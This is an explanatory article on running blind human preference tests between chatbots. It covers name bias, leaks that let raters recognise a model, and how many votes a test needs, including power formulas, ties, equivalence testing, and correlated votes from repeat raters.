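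Even the direction of a name effect is uncertain, because a famous name raises expectations and disappointment can then lower the verdict. Morabito and colleagues found that people's opinion of a model rose or fell depending on whether it had met their expectations, while the quality of their finished work didn't predict the change. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which seeing good ratings beforehand made people judge video games more harshly when they didn't enjoy them.

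The housing office could easily run the missing experiment by splitting its raters at random into three groups and showing them the same drafts with no names, true names or swapped names. The gap between the true and swapped groups would measure the effect of the names. The average of those two groups should be close to the blind result if true and swapped names shift the result by about the same amount in opposite directions. In the Queneau data, the average of 47.8% and 61.5% is 54.7%, and the blind figure was 55.3%. For the reworded paragraphs in Zhu's experiment, the average is 48.2% and the blind figure 48.8%. Averaging the two groups thus cancels the effect of the names, much as shuffling sides cancels a habit of choosing the left-hand answer. But swapping names requires deceiving the raters and telling them afterward, so an office that only wants to pick a chatbot should hide the names.

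Sometimes a test should show the models' names. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) had 24 students compare answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with the names visible, because students normally know which chatbot they are using. Such a test can show which chatbot students will favor in practice, but not how much of their preference comes from the answers. Tenants will never learn which model drafted their letter, so a blind test is also more realistic for the housing office.

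### More votes make a biased result look more certain

Two kinds of error separate a measured win rate from the one the tester wants to know:

measured win rate = true blind win rate + bias + random error

Random error comes from chance in which prompts, answers and raters are sampled, and it is as likely to favor one model as the other. Its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate under the conditions of the test and n is the number of independent decisive votes. Collecting a hundred times as many votes therefore reduces it to a tenth. Bias pushes the result in the same direction every time, and its size does not depend on n.

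Suppose model A would win 47% of decisive votes in a blind test, so B is preferred. Suppose also that A has the more familiar name, and that showing the names raises A's win rate by 6 points, to 53%.

| Decisive votes | Typical random error | Bias | Chance that A gets more votes | Chance that A wins with a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 6 points | 69% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6 points | 97% | 46% |
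| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 6 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 votes, the test will probably put the wrong model ahead, but a careful tester will see that the result could be chance. With 10,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 54%, and the tester will almost certainly announce the wrong winner confidently. The tester can't detect this mistake from the p-value, which accounts only for random error. The calculation is correct for answers labeled with the models' names, but the tester wanted to compare the answers themselves.

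Recruiting more people reduces the bias from brand loyalty only if their loyalties cancel out. That could happen when the two brands are equally popular, but it is unlikely when one is famous and the other is new.

### How raters recognize a model without its name

Hiding the names removes the bias only if raters can't tell which model wrote each response. Morabito and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how much blinding reduces it when the output can reveal the model.

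The most obvious leak is an answer that contains the model's name. In a live chat, a rater can ask which model is answering. In a static test, a prompt such as "What can you help me with?" may produce an answer that names the company. A model may even give the wrong name, which will mislead raters as a false label would. The tester should search every answer for names before the test and treat every name found by the same rule, such as replacing it with "this assistant" or dropping the pair.

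The search for identifying clues has to cover more than the brand name. For an experiment on product pages, *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) replaced the names of brands, products and technologies, along with product codes and web addresses. The researchers expected that a typical phrase or unusual feature might still reveal the brand, so they asked AI models to guess it from the masked page. In a chatbot's answer, similar clues include the name of a built-in tool, a link to a help page or a distinctive citation style.

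A model's style is harder to hide than its name. One model may use headings and bold type while another writes plain paragraphs. A model may also open by praising the question and close by offering further help. Length is another clue to which model wrote an answer, as is speed, unless the tester collected the answers beforehand.

These clues become more useful to raters as a test goes on. A rater who sees the same two models 50 times will learn to recognize their styles, and one answer that names its model can then reveal the source of many others. Giving each rater only a few pairs limits this learning. Mixing in pairs from other models also helps, because raters can no longer assume that every answer without bullet points comes from the same model. Both measures require more raters or more votes, but neither changes the answers.

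### Removing the formatting makes the test less realistic

A tester can also make the answers look alike. The developer of a public site for blind votes between GPT-4o and GPT-5 told both models to write short answers without formatting, "because otherwise it's too easy", according to the newsletter First AI Movers.

An instruction like this changes the content of the answers as well as their appearance. A model that has to be brief leaves things out, and one model may be better at choosing what to leave out. The test then compares how well the two models write short, plain answers, which may not be what anyone will use them for.

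Another option is to let the models write normally and remove the formatting afterward. This keeps the words but can make an answer harder to read, as when eight numbered steps become a dense paragraph or a table of rents becomes a string of figures. The model that used formatting better then loses an advantage that real users would have noticed. Having a third model rewrite both answers in one style also hides catchphrases, but raters then judge the third model's writing.

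The housing office sends plain-text emails, so it loses nothing by testing plain text. If it wanted a chatbot to write a guide for new tenants, headings and lists would be part of the answer's quality. It should then keep the formatting, show both answers in the same font and layout, and accept that some raters may recognize a model.

An office that is unsure could randomly show half of its raters the formatted answers and the other half a plain version. If the win rates are about the same, formatting probably isn't deciding the result, either as a clue to the model's identity or as a real advantage. If they differ, the formatting may have made the answers easier to read or helped raters recognize the model, and the comparison alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

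### Asking raters to guess the model

The tester can check whether the blinding worked by showing each rater one of the pairs again after the last vote and asking which model wrote which answer, with "don't know" as an option. Raters should also say what gave it away, since a leak such as a repeated closing phrase is easy to fix. This guessing question measures what raters believed during the test, while an ABX test measures whether they can learn to recognize a model.

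If 200 raters each guess once, 115 or more correct guesses would be fairly good evidence of a leak, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.04.

Zhu and colleagues ran a check of this kind, in which raters who saw the texts without labels guessed which one a person had written. The raters were right almost exactly half the time for reworded and persuasive paragraphs, and 56.9% of the time for summaries. The researchers concluded that raters couldn't tell the texts apart, but 56.9% is well above chance with 1,800 guesses, so the blinding was probably slightly imperfect for summaries.

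A blind result shifts only slightly if few raters recognize the source. If the other raters guess at random, the share who recognize it is twice the rate of correct guesses minus one. For the summaries, that is 2 × 0.569 − 1, or about 14%. True labels had moved the result for summaries by 15.8 points. If raters who recognized the source reacted as strongly as raters who saw a printed label, recognition would have moved the blind result by about 2 points. Imperfect blinding is therefore much better than none, although 2 points could decide a very close comparison.

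Zhu's raters made their guess before choosing the text they preferred, so the guess may have influenced the choice. Asking for the guess afterward avoids this, but raters may then assume that the answer they liked came from the model they admire. If A wins 60% of the votes and every rater assumes that A wrote the answer they preferred, 60% of the guesses will be correct even though nobody recognized either model.

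The tester can detect this by calculating the share of correct guesses separately for raters who voted for A and raters who voted for B on that pair. In the example, every A voter guesses right and every B voter guesses wrong, so the two shares average 50%, the same as for pure guessing. If raters do recognize the models, the average will be above 50%.

If the check reveals a serious leak, excluding the raters who guessed correctly can introduce a new bias, because a rater's guess may depend on their vote. If most raters who voted for A assume that A wrote the better answer, excluding the correct guessers removes mainly votes for A. It is safer to fix the leak and repeat the test with new raters, or to report the win rate together with the share of correct guesses.

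## How many comparisons are needed?

Even when the models' names are hidden, chance can put the less preferred model ahead. More votes reduce that risk, and the number needed depends mainly on how strong the preference is. If the true win rate is 70%, about 66 decisive votes (those that aren't ties) are usually enough to detect the preference. If it is 52%, the test needs about 6,570.

### From a lead in votes to a formula

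Model A's lead is the number of votes for A minus the number for model B. If A's true win rate is 60%, its preference margin is 0.10, and 100 decisive votes should split about 60 to 40, a lead of 20. With n decisive votes, the expected lead is 2 × margin × n.

Chance will make the actual lead larger or smaller than expected, typically by about √n votes (the standard deviation), or 10 votes when n is 100.

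If raters had no preference, the lead would exceed 1.96 × √n, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. A lead beyond that point therefore has a p-value below 0.05. For 90% power, the expected lead has to lie some way past this point, so that an unlucky sample still clears it. A quantity that follows the bell curve falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its average 10% of the time, so the extra distance is 1.28 × √n. This gives

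2 × margin × n = (1.96 + 1.28) × √n

and, solved for n,

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4 × margin²) = 2.63 / margin²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the formula becomes n = 1.96 / margin². This 1.96 matches the one in the significance threshold only by coincidence. Statisticians call a test of wins against losses a sign test. *Power calculation for sign test*, part of a statistics package, gives the same formula and credits it to a 1987 paper by Noether.

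| True win rate | Preference margin | Decisive votes for 80% power | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 545 | 730 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |

The formula assumes that random variation is as large at a win rate of 70% as at 50%, and it does not account for votes coming in whole numbers. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a version that corrects for both. The corrections change the 90% column by about 2% at most, for example from 263 to 269. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI models favor their own medical answers, gives a similar requirement for a 65% win rate, about 114 observations compared with 117 in the table.

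All these numbers are for independent votes, so a test needs more votes if a few raters cast most of them. A stricter significance threshold also requires more votes, about 40% more for a p-value below 0.01.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed, because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes while the effect of chance grows with its square root. At a true win rate of 60%, 100 votes give an expected lead of 20, and chance typically moves the lead by about 10. At 55%, the expected lead from 100 votes is only 10, but chance still moves it by about 10. Doubling the votes to 200 raises the expected lead to 20, but chance now moves it by about 14. With 400 votes, the expected lead is 40 and chance moves it by about 20, so the lead is again twice the typical effect of chance.

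### A quick rule for reading a result

The 95% margin of error of a win rate is about 1/√n, where n is the number of decisive votes. That is 10 percentage points for 100 votes, 5 for 400, 2 for 2,500 and 1 for 10,000. The formula comes from doubling the typical random error, √(p(1 − p)/n), as Macmillan does in a statistics course, with the win rate p set to 50%. The margin is a little smaller for lopsided results.

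This rule is useful for quickly judging someone else's result, but it's a poor way to plan a test. For a true win rate of 60%, it suggests 100 votes, which give a margin of error of 10 points. The observed win rate will fall below 60% about as often as above it, so a test of that size has only about a 46% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Reaching 90% power takes the 263 votes in the table.

### How often are real contests close?

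Small tests would usually be enough if, in most pairs of chatbots, one won at least 70% of the time. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee investigated whether this is the case, using 34 pairs from Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each and 15 pairs from MT-Bench.

For each pair, Lee estimated a detectability curve, which shows how the chance of detecting the preference grows with the number of votes. A program draws a sample of n votes at random from the pair's votes, returning each one to the pool before drawing the next, and tests whether the sample differs significantly from an even split. After many repetitions, the share of samples with a significant result estimates the chance of detection, or power, at that n. Repeating this for other values of n gives the curve. It rises steeply for lopsided pairs and slowly for close ones, for which the test often fails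 to detect a real preference even with several hundred votes.

Most of the Arena pairs were lopsided. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes (a margin of 0.321), a difference that takes only about 26 votes to detect. But 6 of the 34 pairs had margins of at most 0.10. Their median margin was 0.072, which requires about 506 decisive votes for 90% power, slightly more than the 500 or fewer that Lee regards as typical for an Arena pair. In MT-Bench, 3 of the 15 pairs were that close, with a median margin of 0.037, which requires about 1,900 votes.

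Thirty-four pairs are too few to say how common close contests are. Six of the 34 were close (18%), but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. The figure of 506 is also rough, because the method treats each pair's observed win rate as the true one. With 200 votes, the margin of error is about 0.07, so a pair with an observed margin of 0.072 could be almost even or have twice that margin.

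The pairs may also differ from the choices people face today. MT-Bench dates from 2023, and Lee thinks Arena pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more votes. Someone struggling to choose between two chatbots has usually ruled out the obviously worse ones already, so the result will probably be closer than for the median Arena pair.

Lee also found close contests in other kinds of output. Margins were at most 0.10 for 27 of 66 pairs of models in BigCodeArena, where people compare working programs, and for 710 of 5,016 comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on AI-generated images. The median margins in these close groups were 0.049 and 0.045, for which the formula gives about 1,100 and 1,300 votes. Some of these contests probably look close only by chance, because some comparisons had as few as 10 decisive votes. With 10 votes, a model with a true win rate of 70% wins 4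 to 6 of them about a third of the time.

A better statistical test wouldn't remove the problem. Lee proves that the information in a vote shrinks with the square of the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of votes any test needs. The proof doesn't establish the exact number. For a true win rate of 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, it shows only that any test needs at least about 60 votes, far fewer than the 263 that the ordinary test needs.

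Shaib and colleagues concluded from their study of news summaries that 50 articles are enough to find out which of two models people prefer. They drew 1,000 smaller sets from their 100 judged articles and reported that every set of 50 favored the same model as the full 100. This is expected for GPT-4 against StableLM, because a 79% win rate takes only about 31 decisive votes to detect. The conclusion doesn't extend to close pairs, because sets drawn from the same 100 articles can't show whether another 100 would have given the same winner. StableLM beat FlanT5 on only 54% of the articles. If that is the true win rate, a new test with 50 articles would put FlanT5 ahead about one time in four.

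### Should a pilot set the number of votes?

The formula requires a margin, which the tester doesn't know before the test. Lee recommends estimating it with a pilot, a preliminary test with 30 to 100 decisive votes. In Lee's example, one model wins 28 of 50 pilot votes. That is a win rate of 56% and a margin of 0.06, so the main test should have about 731 decisive votes.

But with 28 wins in 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate is 70%, 66 votes are enough. If it is 52%, the test needs 6,570, and if it is 42%, raters prefer the other model. The estimate of 731 votes is less precise than it looks because the formula treats the observed 56% as the true win rate. With 27 wins instead of 28, the formula would have given about 1,640 votes. With 26 it would have given 6,570, and with 25 it would have given no answer because it would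 have divided by zero.

The method is unreliable even when the true win rate is exactly 56%. About a sixth of pilots would produce 32 or more wins, and the formula would then give a sample size of 134 votes or fewer. A main test of that size would have less than a 30% chance of detecting a 56% win rate. About another sixth of pilots would put the wrong model ahead.

Political scientists face the same problem when planning experiments. In *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, Liu and Yamamoto (2026) prove that the sample size calculated from a pilot has no finite average, because pilots that happen to show almost no effect lead to enormous sample sizes. Even so, of 580 studies registered in 2024 that discussed their sample size, 84 took the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study. A guide for psychologists, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly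 Powered Experiments?*, has a section headed "Pilot studies are next to worthless to estimate effect sizes".

The problem gets worse if testers run the main test only after a promising pilot. Pilots that overestimate the margin are more likely to look promising, so the main tests that go ahead tend to be too small. Sim (2019) gives this warning about medical trials in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* Liu and Yamamoto add that this practice makes the pilot nearly useless for planning. Suppose a tester continues only after a result that leans toward A but isn't significant, say 29 to 32 wins in 50. The formula will then always give a sample size between 134 and 410 votes, a range the tester could have calculated without collecting any votes.

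Lee's advice works better for spotting large margins. In the Arena data, the margins after 50 votes ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as the final margins did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This was possible because the margins varied so much between pairs. Fifty votes can distinguish a win rate of 82% from one of 56%, but not 56% from 51%. If the pilot shows a very large margin, the tester may hardly need a main test.

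### Planning for the smallest difference worth knowing

The tester would do better to ask how large a preference would have to be to change a decision. A pilot can suggest what difference a study may find, but Sim argues that it can't settle which difference is worth finding. In medicine, doctors and patients have to judge this. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens likewise advises researchers to start from the smallest effect that interests them.

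Suppose the housing office already uses model A, and switching to B would mean retraining the staff. The manager decides that retraining is worthwhile only if raters prefer B in at least 60% of decisive votes. The office then needs 263 decisive votes. If B's true win rate is only 53%, the test will probably miss the difference, but the office loses nothing because it wouldn't have switched anyway. If switching were easy and the office sent thousands of letters a month, the manager might care about a win rate of 55% and pay for 1,050 decisive votes.

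Planning for 58% instead of 60% raises the requirement from 263 comparisons to about 410, so the chosen difference and the reason for it belong in the plan that the office writes before the first vote.

When the budget limits the number of votes, the tester can use the formula to find the smallest margin the test can detect. With 90% power, this is about 1.62/√n above a 50% win rate. That means a win rate of 66% with 100 decisive votes, 61.5% with 200, 57% with 500 and 55% with 1,000. If an office can collect only 200 votes but cares about a 55% win rate, the test probably isn't worth running. Publishing the smallest detectable margin next to the win rate, as Lee suggests, also helps readers understand a result that isn't significant.

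### How ties change the total

The table counts only decisive votes, so a test with ties needs more votes in total:

total votes = decisive votes / (1 − share of ties)

To get 263 decisive votes, a tester needs about 329 total votes if 20% are ties and 438 if 40% are. Testers can easily overlook this adjustment. Hoover (2005), in *Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure*, complained that the textbooks and software of the time handled sign tests only for data without neutral outcomes (ties).

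A pilot estimates the share of ties much better than it estimates the margin. If 10 of 50 pilot votes are ties, the true share is probably between 11% and 33%, which puts the total number of comparisons between about 300 and 390, a range narrow enough for a budget. The tester can also continue until the planned number of decisive votes is in. This doesn't favor either model, because the number of ties doesn't show which model is ahead.

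Published tie rates are a weaker guide. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among the well-sampled Arena pairs and 21.1% among the close ones, well below the 30–40% in the datasets of Tang and colleagues. Lee also found that similar models tie more often, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's margin and its tie rate. In Tang and colleagues' data, ties were only slightly less common among the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps. Lee measured similarity using each pair's own votes, while Tang and colleagues used the gap between overall ratings. A tester who expects a close contest should allow for many ties.

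Dropping ties and counting each one as half a win for each side are equally good at detecting a preference, provided that the analyst accounts for the lower variance of results with ties. If 20% of votes are ties and one chatbot wins 60% of the rest, counting ties as half-wins lowers its win rate to 58% and its margin from 0.10 to 0.08. The formula then requires 410 votes in total rather than 329, which seems to support Lee's conclusion that counting ties this way makes a preference harder to detect. But the formula assumes that every vote is a full win or a full loss. A tie leaves the lead unchanged, so results with ties vary less than the formula assumes, and correcting for this brings the total back to about 329.

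Ties matter more for judging how much the preference is worth. A win rate of 60%, excluding ties, could come from 48 wins, 32 losses and 20 ties, or from 12 wins, 8 losses and 80 ties. In the second case, people usually don't care which answer they get. The office should consider the share of ties when it chooses the smallest difference worth detecting.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

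If 100 decisive votes split exactly 50–50, the p-value is 1, but the 95% confidence interval for each model's win rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so the result doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

To support a claim of equality, a tester needs an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. The tester first decides which differences are too small to matter, for example any win rate between 45% and 55%. One test then checks whether the votes rule out a true win rate of 55% or more, and the other whether they rule out 45% or less. If both do at the 5% level, the tester can call the models equivalent within 5 points. It is easier to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies between 45% and 55%, which gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather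 than 95% because each test has a 5% risk of error.

Showing equivalence takes many votes. The formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, gives about 1,080 decisive votes for 90% power when the true win rate is exactly 50%:

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,080

With about 1,080 votes, the 90% interval extends 2.5 points on each side of the observed win rate. That interval fits between 45% and 55% only if the observed win rate is between 47.5% and 52.5%, which happens 90% of the time when the true win rate is 50%. If the true win rate is 51%, the power drops to about 83%. Showing equivalence within 10 points takes about 270 votes, and within 2 points about 6,760.

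A test can find a difference, equivalence, both or neither:

| Votes for A | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion, if differences under 5 points don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40–60% | 42–58% | Unresolved |
| 550 of 1,100 | 47–53% | 47.5–52.5% | Equivalent |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51–53% | 51.2–52.8% | A real preference, but too small to matter |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57–63% | 57.5–62.5% | A preference large enough to matter |

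There is no universal rule for choosing the limits. Tomek and colleagues recommend stating and justifying them prominently, because a tester who sets wide limits can call almost anything equivalent.

The housing office may not need to rule out a difference in both directions. If it wants to switch to a cheaper version of its chatbot, it only has to show that the cheaper version isn't much worse. Ruling out a win rate of 45% or less for the cheaper version takes about 860 decisive votes, assuming the two versions are equally good.

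### An example with 48 wins, 32 losses and 20 ties

A translator choosing between two chatbots runs a blind test on 100 prompts from recent work. Model A wins 48 comparisons, model B wins 32, and 20 are ties.

Without the ties, A won 48 of 80 votes, a win rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 70%. The translator can estimate the p-value with a shortcut from *Sign Test*, a set of McGill University course notes. A's lead is 16 votes. Subtracting 1, because votes come in whole numbers, and dividing by √80 gives 1.68 standard deviations. If each vote were equally likely to go either way, a lead at least this large for either chatbot would occur about 9% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.09.

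Counting ties as half-wins gives A a score of 58%. If the translator entered this into a coin calculator as 58 heads in 100 tosses, the p-value would be 0.13, which is too high because scores that include ties vary less than coin tosses.

The lack of a significant result is only weak evidence against A. Even if A's true win rate were 60%, a test with 80 decisive votes would have only about a 37% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05.

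The translator has to pick one of the two, and this result is a good enough reason to choose A if they cost the same. The low end of the interval is 49%, and even if that were A's true win rate, the translator would lose almost nothing by picking A. If B's true win rate were 55%, a result this good for A would turn up less than 1% of the time. If A cost twice as much as B, though, the same votes would be a weak reason to pay for it.

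Picking the better model takes far fewer votes than proving that it is better. For the better model to be ahead 90% of the time, a test needs about 0.41/margin² decisive votes, roughly a sixth of the number in the table. That is about 41 votes for a true win rate of 60%, 164 for 55% and 1,030 for 52%. At 52%, picking the wrong model does little harm.

A public claim that people prefer A would need much more evidence. The interval still includes an even split, and all 100 verdicts come from one translator, whose taste others may not share. A new test with many raters would need 263 decisive votes to detect a 60% win rate with 90% power, or about 330 prompts if a fifth of the comparisons are ties again. But the 60% comes from 80 decisive votes in what was in effect a pilot, and the true win rate may well be lower. If a 55% win rate would be worth publishing, the translator should plan the test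 to detect that rate, which would take about 1,300 prompts.

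## When do many votes carry the evidence of only a few?

Votes that share a rater or a prompt tend to favor the same chatbot, so they aren't the separate pieces of evidence that the sample-size formulas assume. Five hundred votes from ten people may measure the public's preference no more precisely than about 145 votes from 145 people.

### The design effect

Suppose ten tenants each compare the housing office's two chatbots on 50 emails. One tenant likes short replies and keeps voting for chatbot A because it writes them. The office learns little from each further vote by this tenant, while a vote from someone new would add information about other people.

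The design effect measures the cost of this repetition:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of votes per rater, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much one rater's votes resemble each other. It is 0 if every rater has the same chance of voting for A, and 1 if each rater votes for one model every time. Dividing the total number of votes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information.

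If ρ is 0.05, the tenants' design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so their 500 votes carry about as much evidence as 500 / 3.45 ≈ 145 independent votes. Even a ρ this small means that when the average win rate is 50%, raters' personal win rates typically differ from it by about 11 percentage points.

More votes from the same ten tenants soon add little. If each tenant cast 200 votes instead of 50, the effective sample size would rise only from 145 to 183, and it could never exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200. Detecting a 60% win rate with 90% power takes 263 independent votes, so these ten tenants could never supply enough. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an extreme example with AI raters. When the model with the most repetitive judgments rated each item 20 times instead of 10, the effective number of ratings per item rose only from 1.116 to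 1.123.

Even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyzes a graded test with 12,032 questions in 14 categories. Telling the fourth-ranked model from the fifth seemed to take 432 questions, but correcting for similarity within categories raised that number to 13,621. With about 860 questions per category, a ρ of less than 0.04 is enough to cause this increase.

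Uneven participation reduces the effective sample size further. If one tenant casts 410 of the 500 votes and the other nine cast 10 each, the plain average is still 50 votes per rater. But m should then be an average over votes, not people, so the 410 is counted 410 times. That makes m 338 and the effective sample size only 28. Giving each tenant's win rate equal weight raises the effective sample size to about 74, and limiting the votes per person avoids the problem.

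Liu and colleagues limited each worker to one conversation per pair of chatbots and ballot type, but they counted every turn as an independent vote. One of their forced-choice results, a 62% win rate in 199 votes, came from 20 conversations. Winning one turn didn't consistently help a model win the next, but a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between votes in the same conversation would give it an advantage of only about 2 points, too small to notice in 199 votes. That correlation would reduce the effective sample size to about 137, which is still enough to make a 62% win rate significant.

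### One person's 500 votes

If a single tenant casts all 500 votes and ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 19, with a margin of error of about 23 points. In practice the office couldn't calculate these figures, because one rater's votes contain no information about how much raters differ. The 500 votes describe that tenant's taste and are almost useless for predicting anyone else's.

These votes are still excellent evidence about the tenant, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A translator who wants a chatbot for personal use needs no other raters. If an office has six caseworkers and nobody else will ever use the drafts, all six can vote, and the office doesn't have to generalize to other people. The office still needs to test many emails, because next year's will be different.

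Votes from different raters can also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the people whose preferences companies use to train models often work for the same contractor, in the same region and under similar conditions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* calculates the worst case, in which every vote is correlated with every other. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,051 independent votes. If the correlation between votes is 0.0001, it takes 1,174. If the correlation is 0.001, no number is enough, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1,000. Recruiting 500 students from one course therefore doesn't remove the problem if the course has given them similar ideas about good writing.

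### A test where 140 votes were worth about 30

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* noted in July 2026 that nobody had directly measured ρ among such raters. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) allows a rough estimate for people judging fiction. In that study, seven university students each read 20 pairs of short stories by two OpenAI models, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and the older GPT-4o. The students didn't know which model had written which story, and the order was random.

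GPT-5 won 62.9% of the 140 votes. If the votes were independent, the p-value would be 0.003 and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 70%. The researchers' analysis, which accounts for votes that share a reader or a story, gives an interval from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes an even split. About 30 independent votes would produce an interval that wide.

Most of the extra uncertainty came from differences between readers. The study also compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 at its automatic setting, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over all 60 pairs, one reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%. The published estimates of reader differences imply a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the comparison, although seven readers are too few for a precise figure. For votes on the same pair of stories, ρ was only 0.03. The 0.05 in the tenants'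 example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

### More raters or more prompts?

Raters and prompts both cause repetition, and one formula can account for both:

1 / effective sample size = ρᵣ/R + ρₚ/P + (1 − ρᵣ − ρₚ)/n

R is the number of raters, P the number of prompts and n the number of votes. The correlation between votes by the same rater is ρᵣ, and the correlation between votes on the same prompt is ρₚ. The formula assumes that the tester spreads the votes evenly. The table shows how much evidence 500 votes provide if ρᵣ is 0.05 and ρₚ is 0.10.

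| Raters | Prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 19 |
| 10 | 50 | 115 |
| 10 | 500 | 145 |
| 50 | 50 | 213 |
| 50 | 500 | 345 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |

In a test with 10 raters and 50 prompts, using ten times as many prompts raises the effective sample size by about a quarter, while using five times as many raters nearly doubles it. The tester should compare ρᵣ/R with ρₚ/P and reduce the larger one, which is usually the rater term when there are few raters. But prompts are often easier to get. The housing office has thousands of old emails and has to recruit every new tenant, so it makes sense to use a new email for every vote anyway.

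Extra votes on the same prompt add the least information when raters agree. In *DramaGrow* (2026), five people compared 96 pairs of drama texts without knowing which model wrote them, and all five gave the same verdict on 54 pairs. The paper warns that the resulting 480 votes are not independent samples. Its agreement score of 0.558, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, can serve as a rough estimate of ρₚ. The 480 votes would then be worth about 150 independent votes, even before allowing for the raters' personal tastes.

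A win rate is an average over all prompts, so with the same raters and the same number of votes, spreading the votes over more prompts never makes it less precise. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends the opposite, fewer items with more responses each, sometimes as many as 100. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) also recommends more raters per item. But both papers studied tests that measure how closely a model's labels match people's labels for the same items, such as toxic comments. Those tests require a good estimate of what people think about each item.

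Pandita and colleagues' results support accounting for repeated raters. When their analysis of toxicity labels tracked which people had rated the same batch of comments, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures.

### What large public tests show

Lee tested whether dependence between votes could explain why close contests on Chatbot Arena are so hard to settle. For each pair of models, Lee compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows votes on the same prompt to be correlated. The two were practically identical, with a median ratio of 1.000.

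This result was almost inevitable, because Arena prompts rarely repeat. Among the well-sampled pairs, only one prompt received two votes for the same pair of models. With one vote per prompt, m and the design effect are both 1, whatever the value of ρ. Lee didn't test for correlation between votes by the same person.

That correlation may also matter little on Arena, where the average rater had cast fewer than three votes by January 2024. With that few votes per rater, a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 1.08. The design effect would be larger if a few raters cast a large share of the votes.

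In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tested how many raters a ranking needs. They had 1,915 people make over 120,000 comparisons between seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, then repeated the ranking with smaller groups of raters. With about 100 raters for all seven systems, or about 200 for a set of five, the order nearly matched the full ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. With 200 raters, they needed about 1,000 different sentences to rank five or seven systems and about 500 to rank three.

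These numbers are for voices, and chatbot answers may need more or fewer raters. The number needed also depends on how far apart the systems are. The best system won 70% of its comparisons and the worst 19%, which makes most of the order easy to find. The systems with win rates of 57% and 56% remained tied even with all the data. Anand and colleagues warn that the order settles before the scores do, so small gaps between neighboring systems are still unreliable at 100 to 200 raters.

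### How to analyze votes from repeat raters

The simplest method is to treat each rater, rather than each vote, as one data point. Suppose the ten tenants gave model A 17, 21, 23, 26, 27, 29, 31, 33, 35 and 38 of their 50 votes each. A has 280 of 500 votes, or 56%, and the coin calculation gives a p-value of 0.008. But the tenants' personal win rates for A range from 34% to 76%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Dividing that by √10, for ten raters, gives a typical error of 4.1 points. With so few raters, the 95% margin is 2.26 times the typical error instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from 47% to 65%, and the p-value is about 0.18.

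Clustered standard errors extend this method to raters with different numbers of votes. The software adds up each rater's deviations from the overall win rate before squaring them, so votes that lean the same way increase the standard error more if they come from one person than if they come from several. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) uses clustered standard errors for a survey in which most people rated eight short descriptions, because ordinary ones would have made the results look too certain.

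Another option is to resample whole raters. A program draws at random from the ten tenants ten times, allowing repeats, and includes all of a tenant's votes each time that tenant is drawn. It calculates the win rate, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For the tenants, that range is about 48% to 64%, which is slightly too narrow because resampling tends to understate uncertainty when there are few raters.

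Resampling stories but not readers can produce a false winner. When the researchers in the story experiment resampled only pairs of stories, keeping the same seven readers each time, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the repetitions. Of the experiment's 18 results (three model comparisons on six questions each), 10 were significant when the researchers resampled stories, but only 5 were when they resampled readers.

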